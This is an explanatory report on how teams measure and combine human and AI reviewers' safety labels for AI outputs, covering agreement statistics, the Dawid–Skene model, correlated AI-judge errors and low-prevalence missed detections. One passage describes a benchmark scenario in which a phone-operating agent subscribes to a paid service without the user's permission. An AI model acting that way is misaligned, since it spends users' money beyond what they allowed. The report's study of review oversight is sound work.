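Observed disagreement is how often two labels on the same output differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all reviewers' labels combined would differ. Ana and Ben's labels differ on 5% of outputs. Together they gave 100 unsafe labels and 1,900 safe ones, and two labels drawn from those 2,000 differ 9.5% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.05 / 0.095, or 0.47, the same as kappa. Alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement. For severity grades from 0 to 3, one version squares the difference, so a disagreement between 0 and 3 counts nine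 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

### Asking the same reviewer twice

Two reviewers may disagree because they have different standards or because they apply the same standard inconsistently. A team can tell which by running a test–retest comparison, in which reviewers label some of the same outputs again after enough time to forget their first labels.

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same view of every output, but each accidentally picks the wrong label 5% of the time. They will agree on 90.5% of outputs, because their labels match when both are right or both are wrong. If Ana labels the outputs again, she will match her own earlier labels equally often. When reviewers agree with each other about as often as they agree with themselves, most of the disagreement is probably accidental. If Ana and Ben each repeat 99% of their own labels but agree with each other on only 85% of outputs, nearly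 all of the disagreement comes from stable differences, and asking them to be more careful won't help.

A team with a budget of 500 readings could include 50 outputs that the same reviewers labelled a month earlier, without marking them as repeats. If five of the labels changed, the estimated rate of change would be 10%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 22%. The repeats should include outputs that the reviewers flagged the first time, because anyone will look consistent on obviously harmless text. If the review policy changed in the meantime, a changed label may be correct.

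Agreement between reviewers can't replace having each reviewer label the same item twice. In Chung and colleagues' email study, for example, agreement among five analysts fell, but nobody labelled the same email twice, so the fall doesn't show whether each analyst's own standard had changed. The agreement figures below have the same limitation, because they compare people's labels with other people's or with a reference label.

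### Figures from 2026

Four studies from 2026 measured how far reviewers agreed about AI outputs or requests to AI systems, and each asked reviewers a different question. Zhou and colleagues had two people read 185 answers to harmful requests without knowing which model wrote them. The reviewers decided whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it gave useful help in causing the harm.

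He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, asked what an AI assistant should do when a request comes with a picture. If someone asks for the lift and the picture shows a fire, the assistant should warn them and suggest a safe way out. If the user needs advice about a fire extinguisher with an unreadable label, the assistant should first find out what type it is. Two people from a pool of five labelled each case "allow", "warn", "review" (check something first) or "refuse".

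*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a phone. If an agent trying to download a song reaches a page that requires a paid subscription, asking the user first is safe and subscribing without permission is unsafe. Tapping somewhere irrelevant does no harm but doesn't show good judgement, so the researchers gave such actions a third label. Two professionals who knew mobile apps well labelled the actions.

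Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, built a set of requests and responses from AI regulations in 13 language settings. Five AI models labelled every item, and the researchers kept only items on which at least four models agreed. Ten people recruited online then labelled each item in a sample of 1,040 while able to see the relevant rule.

| Study and question | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
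|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: did it refuse? | 185 | 98.9% | 0.946 |
| Zhou and colleagues: did it help with the harm? | 183 | 99.5% | 0.963 |
| He and colleagues: which of four actions? | 27,819 | 85.5% | 0.755 |
| Tang and colleagues: which of three outcomes, representative cases | 158 | 86.1% | 0.781 |
| Tang and colleagues: the same, borderline cases | 40 | 85.0% | 0.748 |
| Zhao and colleagues: does it break this rule? | 1,040 | 81.6% (match with AI-made labels) | not given |
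| Zhao and colleagues: the same, borderline responses only | 260 | 72.6% (match with AI-made labels) | not given |

The two BabelSafe figures measure how often people matched the AI models' labels, not how often they agreed with each other. Two people who each match 72.6% of the labels could agree with each other on between 45% and 100% of the responses.

The mismatches were also concentrated on certain responses. If every response had been equally likely to cause a mismatch, a majority of the ten people would have matched the AI-made label on about 89% of responses, but they did so on only 82.7%. On the other 45 of the 260 responses, at least five of the ten people rejected the AI-made label. Some of those labels may be wrong, and some of the responses may be unclear.

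### Why the figures differ so much

The difficulty of the cases explains part of the range. Most refusals are easy to recognise, which probably helped Zhou and colleagues' reviewers. Zhao and colleagues deliberately removed that clue by using safe responses that start by engaging with a harmful request, avoid phrases such as "I cannot", and then steer towards something harmless. People matched 88.1% of the labels on the simplest requests but only 72.6% on these borderline responses. Matches on responses varied much less by language, from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese.

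Tang and colleagues found almost no difference in agreement between representative and borderline cases, but 40 borderline cases are too few to rule out a difference. Their kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.91. Zhou and colleagues' kappa of 0.963 also depends on very few cases, since only 15 of the 185 answers were unsafe. They left out two ratings that reviewers had marked as uncertain, and counting both as disagreements would reduce kappa to about 0.89.

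More categories give reviewers more ways to disagree, but they also make chance agreement less likely. Based on the published figures, chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement on refusals and 41% on He and colleagues' four actions. Comparing 98.9% with 85.5% therefore exaggerates the gap. Some disagreements may also have little effect on a review queue. If "warn" and "review" would both send an output to a senior reviewer, the team can merge them before calculating agreement. He and colleagues' reviewers agreed more often on that distinction (91.0% of cases) than on the four actions overall.

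Training and experience may also affect agreement. If the five people in He and colleagues' pool shared the work equally, each gave about 11,000 labels. Zhao and colleagues told their online reviewers that they needed no expertise. But those reviewers only had to apply one rule that the researchers had already chosen, while safety reviewers often have to work out which of many rules applies. None of the four studies varied training alone, so its effect is unclear.

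Sampling can change kappa even when the reviewers stay the same. Suppose Ana and Ben each catch 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones, and they make their mistakes independently. In the hypothetical pool of 10,000 outputs, 60 of the first 500 and 40 of the remaining 9,500 are unsafe.

| Outputs that both reviewers label | Share unsafe | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test set that is half unsafe | 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
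| The first 500 in the queue | 12% | 96% | 0.81 |
| A random sample of the other 9,500 | 0.4% | 98% | 0.24 |

Kappa falls to 0.24 in the last row because safe outputs far outnumber unsafe ones. Even with an error rate of 1%, most of the outputs that either reviewer flags in that row are false alarms. Careful reviewers can therefore have a low kappa in an audit sample, and a high kappa on a test set full of violations doesn't show how well they will agree on ordinary traffic. A team should measure agreement separately at the top of its queue and in its audit sample.

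### Slips, unclear rules and different values

Even a well-measured kappa doesn't show why reviewers disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes. A reviewer may make a mistake, such as labelling the user's question instead of the model's answer. The review policy may be unclear, as when a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a model may quote an insult to explain what it means. Or reviewers may understand the policy in the same way but have different values, and so disagree about what is harmful.

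Better training and quality checks can reduce reviewers' mistakes, and clearer wording can help when the policy is unclear. These measures won't settle disagreements over values, so the team has to decide whose view the labels should represent. It can be hard to tell whether reviewers disagree because of unclear wording or different values, because clarifying a vague rule means choosing one meaning, and reviewers who read it differently may object to that choice.

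Changing the rules can change many of the labels. Tang and colleagues scored the same 200 actions by Gemini 3.1 Pro under two sets of rules about what an agent may do without asking the user again. The share counted as unsafe was 7.5% under the first set and 34.0% under the second. Two reviewers who each applied a different set without error would therefore disagree on at least a quarter of the actions.

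A team can often identify the cause of a disagreement by returning the disputed outputs to the reviewers. If one of them changes the label on a second reading, the first label was probably a slip. If both keep their labels and explain the rule differently, the policy needs clearer wording. If they still disagree after the team clarifies it, different values are a more likely explanation.

But explanations take time to collect, and people can't always say accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore tried to work out each reviewer's rules from the labels alone. They listed features, such as a mention of ammunition or a model changing the subject, and used software to mark which features each output had. Then they trained a small model to predict each reviewer's labels from those features. One version learns rules such as "unsafe if the output has both feature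 A and feature B" and treats everything else as safe. Comparing two reviewers' rules shows where their standards seem to differ.

To test the method, the researchers told GPT-4o to label weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The small models detected the difference. In a broader test on labels from five AI models, the small models predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels they had not seen in training, so the rules are only a rough guide to how an annotator decides.

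The same study found that pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of items when labelling answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances. The annotators were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small Qwen models. The researchers expect people to disagree more, because earlier work on safety labelling found that they do, but they didn't measure human disagreement on these items.

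### What 123 reviewers made of the same conversations

Oesterling and colleagues took their human labels from DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people each judged whether a chatbot's response was safe in 350 conversations where users were trying to provoke it. The dataset also includes safety experts' labels and each reviewer's gender, age, education, and race or ethnicity.

Some reviewers flagged conversations because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. This was a mistake, because the task was to judge the chatbot. Others flagged responses that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called the examples of both kinds safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either, and a reviewer could reasonably argue that a friendly follow-up question encourages the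 user to continue. Retraining these reviewers to match the experts would raise agreement, but the team would still need to decide whether it wanted the experts' reading of the policy.

Reviewers' judgments also differed by age and education. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot later talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most Millennial reviewers considered this unsafe, while most reviewers from Generation X or older did not. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Most college-educated reviewers called this unsafe, but most of those with a high school education or less called it safe.

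Individual examples like these are weak evidence of a difference between groups. If reviewers in both groups were equally likely to call a conversation safe or unsafe, the two majorities would differ about half the time by chance. The researchers also checked how many of the disagreements between two groups their rules could explain. They didn't count how often the same rules apply to conversations on which the groups agree, so this check can't rule out coincidence. They don't claim that age or education causes the differences, and they warn against using group results to predict an individual's opinion.

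The results are still a reason for a safety team to consider who its reviewers are. Most groups in DICES considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had called safe. If nearly all of a team's reviewers come from one group, they may agree closely with each other and still give low-risk labels to outputs that other users would find harmful. The classifier would learn those labels and rank similar outputs lower in the queue.

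### When the guidelines keep changing

Even reviewers with similar values need stable rules. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. One reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, according to *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Tom's Hardware).

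Project Lily's reviewers rated the quality of replies, not their safety. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reported that they scored several versions of a reply from one to seven. The project's aims included less flattery and fewer emojis. Manual checks for users who might hurt someone were separate. One reviewer's complaint doesn't show how often the guidelines led to conflicting ratings.

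The same faults would cause trouble in a safety queue. If the guidelines contradict themselves, two careful reviewers can follow them and still give opposite labels. If the guidelines change, labels that were correct at the time can become wrong. Suppose a team decides in June that general information about adult drug doses is safe. Reviewers would label such answers unsafe in May and safe in July, and a classifier trained on both months' labels would tend to give new ones a risk somewhere in between. If the team stores the version of the review policy with each label, it can find the May labels that the change affects and have reviewers recheck them.

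## Combining conflicting labels and weighting unreliable reviewers

Reviewers make mistakes and disagree even under a stable review policy, but a team still needs one score for each output. Mistakes spoil the ranking mainly when they are more common on some kinds of output than on others.

### What label errors do to the order

Suppose reviewers flag a safe output by mistake with probability r0 and miss an unsafe one with probability r1, and both rates are the same for all outputs. If an output's true chance of being unsafe is p, then

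P(labelled unsafe) = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1) × p

Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues derived this relation in 2013. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extended it to error rates that differ from item to item.

With r0 at 5% and r1 at 10%, an output with a 1% true chance of being unsafe has a 5.85% chance of being labeled unsafe, and one with a 50% true chance has a 47.5% chance. As long as r0 + r1 is below 1, a higher true chance means a higher chance of an unsafe label, so a classifier trained on enough of these labels can still learn the right order. If r0 + r1 equals 1, the labels carry no information, and if it is above 1, the order reverses.

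The errors slow learning because they shrink the gaps between outputs and add noise. At these error rates, a team would need more than three times as many labels to tell a group that is 1% unsafe from one that is 5% unsafe.

Label errors also distort risk estimates, which need to be calibrated when outputs are ranked by both risk and severity. A risk of 1% becomes 5.85%, while one of 20% becomes only 22%, so unlikely but severe harms move too far up the queue. A team that knows its error rates can correct each estimate by subtracting r0 and dividing the result by 1 − r0 − r1.

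Reviewer errors distort the ranking more when error rates differ between types of answer. Suppose 20% of rude-sounding answers are unsafe and reviewers catch 90% of those, while 40% of answers about drug doses are unsafe and reviewers catch only 30%, because few of them know the right dose. If they also flag 5% of the safe answers in each group, they will label 22% of the rude-sounding answers unsafe and 15% of the dosing answers. A classifier trained on these labels then ranks the rude-sounding answers as riskier, although they are unsafe half as often, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct it.

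Menon and colleagues proved that some uneven errors leave the order unchanged. Their main condition is that errors are most common where the true chance is near 50% and become rarer towards 0% and 100%. This describes reviewers hesitating over borderline cases fairly well, but it doesn't fit a dangerous dose that any pharmacist would recognise and most reviewers would miss.

They also tested borderline errors on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping the labels of the most easily confused digits most often. With 30% of the training labels flipped, an ordinary linear classifier correctly identified 94% of the test digits. With 45% flipped, it correctly identified 69%, compared with 81% for a method designed for such errors. However, both digits were common in that data, while unsafe outputs are usually uncommon in safety review.

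### Majority vote when violations are rare

In the hypothetical pool of 10,000 outputs with 100 unsafe ones, a reviewer who catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would make 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 15% of the flags would be right. Among the first 500 outputs in the ranked queue, 60 of which are unsafe, the same reviewer would make 54 correct flags and 22 false ones, so about 71% would be right. False flags are therefore a much bigger problem in an audit sample than at the top of the queue.

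The usual remedy is to have several people label each output and use the majority label. The table shows the results different voting rules would give if three such reviewers read the whole pool and made mistakes independently.

| Rule for flagging an output | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's label | 90 | 495 |
| At least two of three reviewers | 97 | 72 |
| Any of three reviewers | 100 | 1,412 |
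| All three reviewers | 73 | 1 |

Majority vote improves both columns but triples the reading. The team can get the same verdicts with fewer readings by sending an output to the third reviewer only if the first two disagree. That would happen about 960 times, so the total would be about 21,000 readings instead of 30,000.

A majority vote counts every reviewer equally, even if one catches nearly everything and another is often wrong. It also ignores the base rate.

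### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight reviewers by their reliability. They worked with anaesthetists' assessments of patients before surgery, and nobody had the correct answers for these assessments. The data come with the software package *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Rating Data* and cover 45 patients and five anaesthetists. One of the anaesthetists assessed every patient three times, several weeks apart.

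For safe-or-unsafe labels, the model estimates the base rate and two figures for each reviewer. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of safe outputs that the reviewer passes. If the team knew which outputs were unsafe, it could calculate these figures by counting. If it knew the figures, it could calculate each output's chance of being unsafe. It knows neither, so the software alternates between the two calculations:

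1. It starts by giving each output a provisional chance of being unsafe, such as the share of its reviewers who flagged it.
2. It uses those chances to estimate the base rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. An output with a chance of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of an unsafe output and 0.2 of a safe one.
3. It uses the new estimates to recalculate every output's chance of being unsafe.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

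Step 3 is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose 10% of the outputs in a queue are unsafe. Reviewer 1, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, labels an output unsafe. Reviewer 2, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8, labels it safe. The two possibilities have these weights:

- unsafe: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036
- safe: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.036

The weights are equal, so the output has a 50% chance of being unsafe. If the reviewers had given the opposite labels, the chance would be about 3%. Majority vote would treat both cases as a tie.

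The output with a 50% chance is a good candidate for another reading. If a third reviewer as reliable as reviewer 1 also flagged it, the chance would rise to 95%, and if that reviewer passed it, the chance would fall to about 10%.

The estimates need enough overlap between reviewers. When two reviewers label the same outputs, their labels give four counts with a known total, so only three are independent, but the model has five unknowns. With a third reviewer, there are seven independent counts and seven unknowns. The starting point also matters, because a solution in which every reviewer is usually right fits the labels exactly as well as its mirror image, in which every reviewer is usually wrong.

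Sensitivity is especially hard to estimate when unsafe outputs are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer who reads 100 random outputs will see about one unsafe output, which is almost no evidence of how many they miss. Carpenter (2011) extended the model to people judging whether documents were relevant to a search. His version lets any subset of the reviewers label each document, uses some documents with known answers, and shares information between reviewers, so that a reviewer with few labels gets an estimate close to the average.

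### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another, given an output's true label. If most reviewers miss the same harm, the model treats their agreement as strong evidence that the output is safe and rates any reviewer who noticed the harm as less reliable.

Researchers have measured shared mistakes most directly in AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from 2024 and 2025 decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

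effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The panel of nine judges, with a correlation of 0.39, was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid–Skene model got 70.7% of answers correct on one dataset, compared with 72.0% for majority vote, and 89.5% on another, compared with 88.7% for majority vote.

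Kohli estimated that panels of people would be worth about four to six independent votes. The estimate comes from drawing ten labels at random from everyone's combined answers, so it treats the people as interchangeable. It therefore misses any blind spots shared within a group, such as reviewers who attended the same training or speak only one language.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same problem in much newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their errors on 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset had a correlation of 0.60, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They chose the correct answer 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was correct 68% of the time.

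Combining the three with three Gemini models and five small open models raised the majority's accuracy to 71%, because the small models made different mistakes. A difference of three points on 300 pairs could be chance. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing several voting rules on a small set of trusted labels before choosing one. When they automated that choice for eight datasets of factual claims, the result was plain majority vote every time.

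Software can also model the dependence between judges directly, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes. But this can't detect a harm that every judge missed, so a team needs at least some labels from people who would recognise it.

### CLARA at Facebook

Facebook used an extended Dawid–Skene model to combine its moderators' decisions. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that estimated the rate of violations, each reviewer's error rates and the true label of each post. The system also treated a machine-learning model's score as if it came from another reviewer.

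The system saved the most reviews by requesting another only when its confidence in a decision was too low. Facebook (2020) reports that this took up to 20% fewer reviews than majority vote in production. The company illustrated the trade-off between accuracy and cost with simulated correct answers and simulated mistakes, which don't show how accurate the live decisions were.

CLARA gave each reviewer fixed error rates, but Facebook observed that reviewers made more mistakes on difficult posts. Its successor, Theodon, lets the rates vary with a classifier's score for the post. A reviewer might have a sensitivity of 0.95 on posts with high scores and 0.6 on posts with middling scores. In *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022), Theodon improved a measure of ranking quality by 1% to 4% over the best existing methods on public datasets.

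Theodon can't fully solve the problem of subtle harms. If the classifier gives a dangerous dose and a harmless recipe the same low score, Theodon will treat a reviewer as equally reliable on both. Posts at Meta also typically had no more than three labels each, and violations often made up less than 0.1% of content, so there was little evidence about what reviewers missed.

### A second opinion, a new output or an expert

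A team with some reading time left can check old labels or read new outputs. Suppose one reviewer has read the first 500 outputs in the example queue. The reviewer flagged 54 correctly and 22 incorrectly, and passed 424 as safe, of which 6 were unsafe.

A second, equally reliable reviewer could check the 76 flagged outputs. If the two make mistakes independently, the second would reject about 21 of the 22 false flags but also about 5 of the 54 correct ones. This is worth doing if a false flag has serious consequences, such as suspending a user. Someone still has to settle the outputs on which the two disagree, or the team will miss those 5 or so violations.

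Checking the 424 passed outputs is much less productive. The second reviewer would find about 5 of the 6 missed violations, or one for every 79 outputs read. If 5% of the next outputs in the queue are unsafe, the reviewer would find one violation for every 22 of those read. Reading new outputs finds more violations unless fewer than about 1.4% of them are unsafe. A team may still want to recheck some passed outputs in its most severe categories, especially if the people who passed them lacked the relevant expertise.

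New outputs are often more useful for training too, because each adds an example that the classifier hasn't seen. However, if no two reviewers ever read the same output, the team can't compare the reviewers directly. *Learning From Noisy Labels by Regularized Estimation of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, 2019) notes that many labels per example are usually unaffordable, and estimates the annotators' error rates while training the classifier. The classifier's prediction then partly serves as a second opinion. If the classifier tends to make the same mistakes as the reviewers, though, its predictions will confirm those mistakes.

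The remaining option is adjudication, in which someone with more expertise or authority settles a disputed label. He and colleagues used an elaborate version for their four-action labels. After two people had labelled each case, a model looked for further cases to question. For each disputed case, a lead adjudicator and a different model each proposed an answer. Three people who had not been involved then voted on the proposals without knowing their source, so they couldn't defer to the lead adjudicator.

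The two people disagreed on about 4,000 of the 27,819 cases. If the lead adjudicator and the three voters each read every disputed case, they would add about 16,000 readings to the original 56,000, or 29%, not counting the cases that only the model flagged. A safety team could reserve this procedure for outputs where the decision has serious consequences and let one senior reviewer settle the others.

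Adjudicated labels can also help estimate reviewers' error rates. But disputed cases are harder than average, so measuring reviewers only on those cases would make them look less reliable than they are. The expert should also label some random outputs, including ones on which the reviewers agreed.

### How averaging can erase a real harm

Suppose three people review an answer about a child's medicine, in a queue where 10% of outputs are unsafe. A pharmacist with a sensitivity of 0.9 flags it, and two colleagues with sensitivities of 0.6 pass it. All three have a specificity of 0.95. Majority vote labels the answer safe, but step 3 of the Dawid–Skene calculation gives it a 26% chance of being unsafe.

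But a sensitivity of 0.6 is an average over all kinds of harm. If the two colleagues catch only 10% of dosing errors, their labels are almost no evidence that this answer is safe, and the chance that it is harmful rises to 64%. To get this right, the team would have to estimate reviewers' reliability separately for each kind of harm, or send dosing answers to people who know about doses.

In other disputes, no expert can say who is right, because the reviewers have different values. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every output has one true label, so it treats someone who consistently flags what most people accept as a reviewer with low specificity. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Humans Hallucinate Too* that this kind of weighting can discount unusual views even when they are internally consistent.

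They also tested whether language models would accept labels for emotions and moral views expressed in text. The models rejected combined labels more often than individual annotators' labels. This suggests that combining annotators' labels can make them less reasonable, although this conclusion depends on the models' judgment of what is reasonable.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined annotators' decisions about whether posts were hateful or merely offensive. Its results suggest that majority labels make a classifier overconfident on the posts that annotators disagree about. The study only hypothesizes that the same effect occurs in safety classifiers. Each post had three annotators, too few to tell whether a two-to-one split came from different values or from one person misreading the post.

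The wording of the question can also hide such differences. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, most annotators judged an image less harmful to themselves than to other people. This gap was about a third as large among Black annotators as among White annotators, which suggests that the two groups had different "others" in mind. A team could ask separately whether an output would harm the reviewer and whether it would harm someone else, and keep both answers.

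### Keeping the distribution of labels

A team can store how many reviewers chose each label instead of reducing the labels to one verdict. If 3 of 10 reviewers flag one output and none flag another, a majority vote labels both safe. Scoring each output by the share of reviewers who flagged it gives 0.3 and 0. If the disputed output has a severity of 10, its priority is 0.3 × 10 = 3 before adjusting for reading time, so a senior reviewer would probably see it.

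The classifier can also learn from these shares, treating the disputed output as 0.3 of an unsafe example and 0.7 of a safe one. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) compares three ways to train a classifier on uncertain labels. Training on the probabilities works best, followed by choosing a label at random according to those probabilities, and then by majority vote. The paper's probabilities come from a model of the raters, so they already allow for differences in the raters' accuracy.

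A team can sometimes preserve the distribution of reviewers' judgments with one reading per output instead of ten. Suppose 30% of reviewers would flag a certain kind of answer, and the team assigns 1,000 such answers to reviewers at random, one reviewer per answer. Reviewers will flag about 300 of them, and a well-calibrated classifier trained on these labels will give similar answers a score near 0.3. If one person labeled all 1,000, the score would reflect only that person's view.

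A score of 0.3 now means that about 30% of reviewers would flag the output, not that it has a 30% chance of being unsafe. The score could come from three in ten reviewers who always flag such outputs, or from ten reviewers who each flag them by accident 30% of the time. The team can distinguish these cases with a test–retest comparison if it also records who gave each label.

Storing reviewers' identities also lets the team estimate how a particular group would judge an output. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) discusses a method called jury learning, in which the team chooses the make-up of a panel and software predicts how its members would vote. For a post about a religious minority, the team might give members of that minority half the seats. Choosing the seats is a value judgement, but at least a visible one, whereas in a majority vote each group's influence depends on how many reviewers it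 happens to have.

Another approach, which Oesterling and colleagues suggest for the DICES conversations, is to add the rules learned from under-represented groups to those learned from the majority, so that software flags an output if any group's rules do. Extra rules can only increase the number of flags. If the team can review only a fixed number of outputs, each one added this way takes the place of another, so the team should first check how many of the new flags its reviewers uphold.

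Small panels limit how much combining or weighting labels can help. If one of three reviewers flags an output, the share of all reviewers who would flag it could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. For a severe harm, the team could send every split decision to an expert. For mild rudeness, it could use the score as is and assign the extra reviews to other outputs.

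## How the order of the queue affects the reviewers

Ranking the queue can change a reviewer's error rates, because people judge an output partly by what they have just read and what they expect to find, and ranking affects both. In the hypothetical pool of 10,000 outputs, 12% of the first 500 are unsafe, so a reviewer who spends three minutes on each comes across an unsafe one about every 25 minutes. Only 0.42% of the other 9,500 are unsafe, so a reviewer reading an audit sample of them at the same pace would come across one about every 12 hours.

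### Missing what is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also decided more quickly that a picture contained none. The researchers suggested that repeated correct "no" answers led people to give up sooner on later pictures. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the base rate.

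Professionals show the effect too. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested screeners on several sets of bags. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, banned objects were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth, and rare again in the last. The screeners were better at finding them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last. Practice may explain some of the gain, since the screeners had already done three sets by then.

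For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread these over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. The table gives the miss rates, as reported in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. It also includes results from a 2007 follow-up to the tool experiment, which used realistic baggage X-rays, and from players of a baggage-scanning game, as reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

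| Task | Missed when targets were rare | Missed when targets were more common |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among other objects | 30% (targets in 1% of pictures) | 7% (in 50%) |
| Baggage X-rays | 46% (in 2%) | 20% (in 50%) |
| Mammograms | 30% (ordinary clinical work) | 12% (in 50%) |
| Baggage-scanning game | 73% (each item in under 0.15%) | 8% (in over 1%) |

Unsafe outputs are rare in the unread part of the pool, as cancer is in breast screening, where about three or four women in 1,000 have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. If reviewers missed 30% of the unsafe outputs in an audit sample, the estimated number of unsafe outputs left in the unread part would on average be 28 instead of 40.

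The effect may also reach the top of the queue. A 12% share of unsafe outputs is far above the base rate, but it is close to the 10% that psychologists usually count as rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or lower. The baggage game also suggests that the frequency of each kind of target matters. Even if one output in eight is unsafe, a leaked password may appear in only one in a thousand, and reviewers may be less alert to it than to the rudeness they see often.

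### What carries over to reading

All of these experiments used images, but a model's output, like an X-ray, stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. People can therefore miss something in either because they stop looking too soon. In older studies of attention, by contrast, the signal appeared only briefly.

People searching for a rare target can miss it because they never look at it, or because they look at it without recognising it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 people who were searching for a rare T or O among similar shapes. In ordinary trials, people missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at 18% of the targets and looked at the other 14% without recognising them. A reviewer who skims a log of a thousand commands can miss harm in both ways, whereas one who reads every word of a short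 answer can only fail to recognise it. The low-prevalence effect is therefore more likely to carry over to long agent logs than to short answers, although these experiments didn't test either.

Lapses of attention could affect both. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people missed the rare targets mainly because their attention wandered.

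Reviewers can also flag too much when violations are rare. People widen a category as examples of it become scarce, an effect psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who hasn't seen a serious violation all morning might start to flag mild rudeness. Patrick Cox's *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (2026) compares the two effects and examines the role of feedback.

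### Long runs of the same answer

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found another way an uneven mix can mislead people. They first tested three rules for sending a model's difficult cases to a person. All three sent a disproportionate share of whichever class had been rare in training. On chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the rules sent people about 10% of all cases but between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. This shows that a routing rule can give people a very different mix of cases from the one in the pool, although a safety team would welcome this particular difference because those are the cases it wants people to see.

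The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Some people got an even mix, and others got a 90–10 split in one direction or the other. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 79% when they made up 10% of the images, 72% when they made up half and 62% when they made up 90%. People did worse on the common kind, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

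A possible explanation is that people expect the answers to be roughly balanced, so after a long run of "smooth" they start to doubt themselves and answer "not smooth". In the uneven sets, people's changes of answer were less accurate after longer runs. This fits the explanation, but Pesenti and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory. Everyone got the same instructions, so nobody knew in advance that their mix would be uneven. Becker's participants, by contrast, first practised on trials where targets were just as rare.

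Self-doubt of this kind would add false flags to a review queue. Safe outputs make up 88% of the first 500, almost the same imbalance as in the galaxy sets. If a reviewer's false-flag rate rose from 5% to 10%, they would wrongly flag 44 of the 440 safe outputs instead of 22, compared with 54 correct flags. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven. This could reduce the self-doubt, but reviewers who know that violations are rare might also stop looking sooner.

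### Hours of watching and months of approving

Attention also fades during long periods of monitoring, an effect psychologists call vigilance decline, which Norman Mackworth demonstrated in 1948. Long sessions are especially difficult when events are rare. In simulated video surveillance reported by Carnegie Mellon University, people missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and 25% when 25 appeared. Most of the missed threats were obvious, such as someone brandishing a knife. Shorter tasks may not show a decline. In the galaxy study, accuracy stayed level across all 150 images, though sorting an image is much quicker than reviewing an agent's session.

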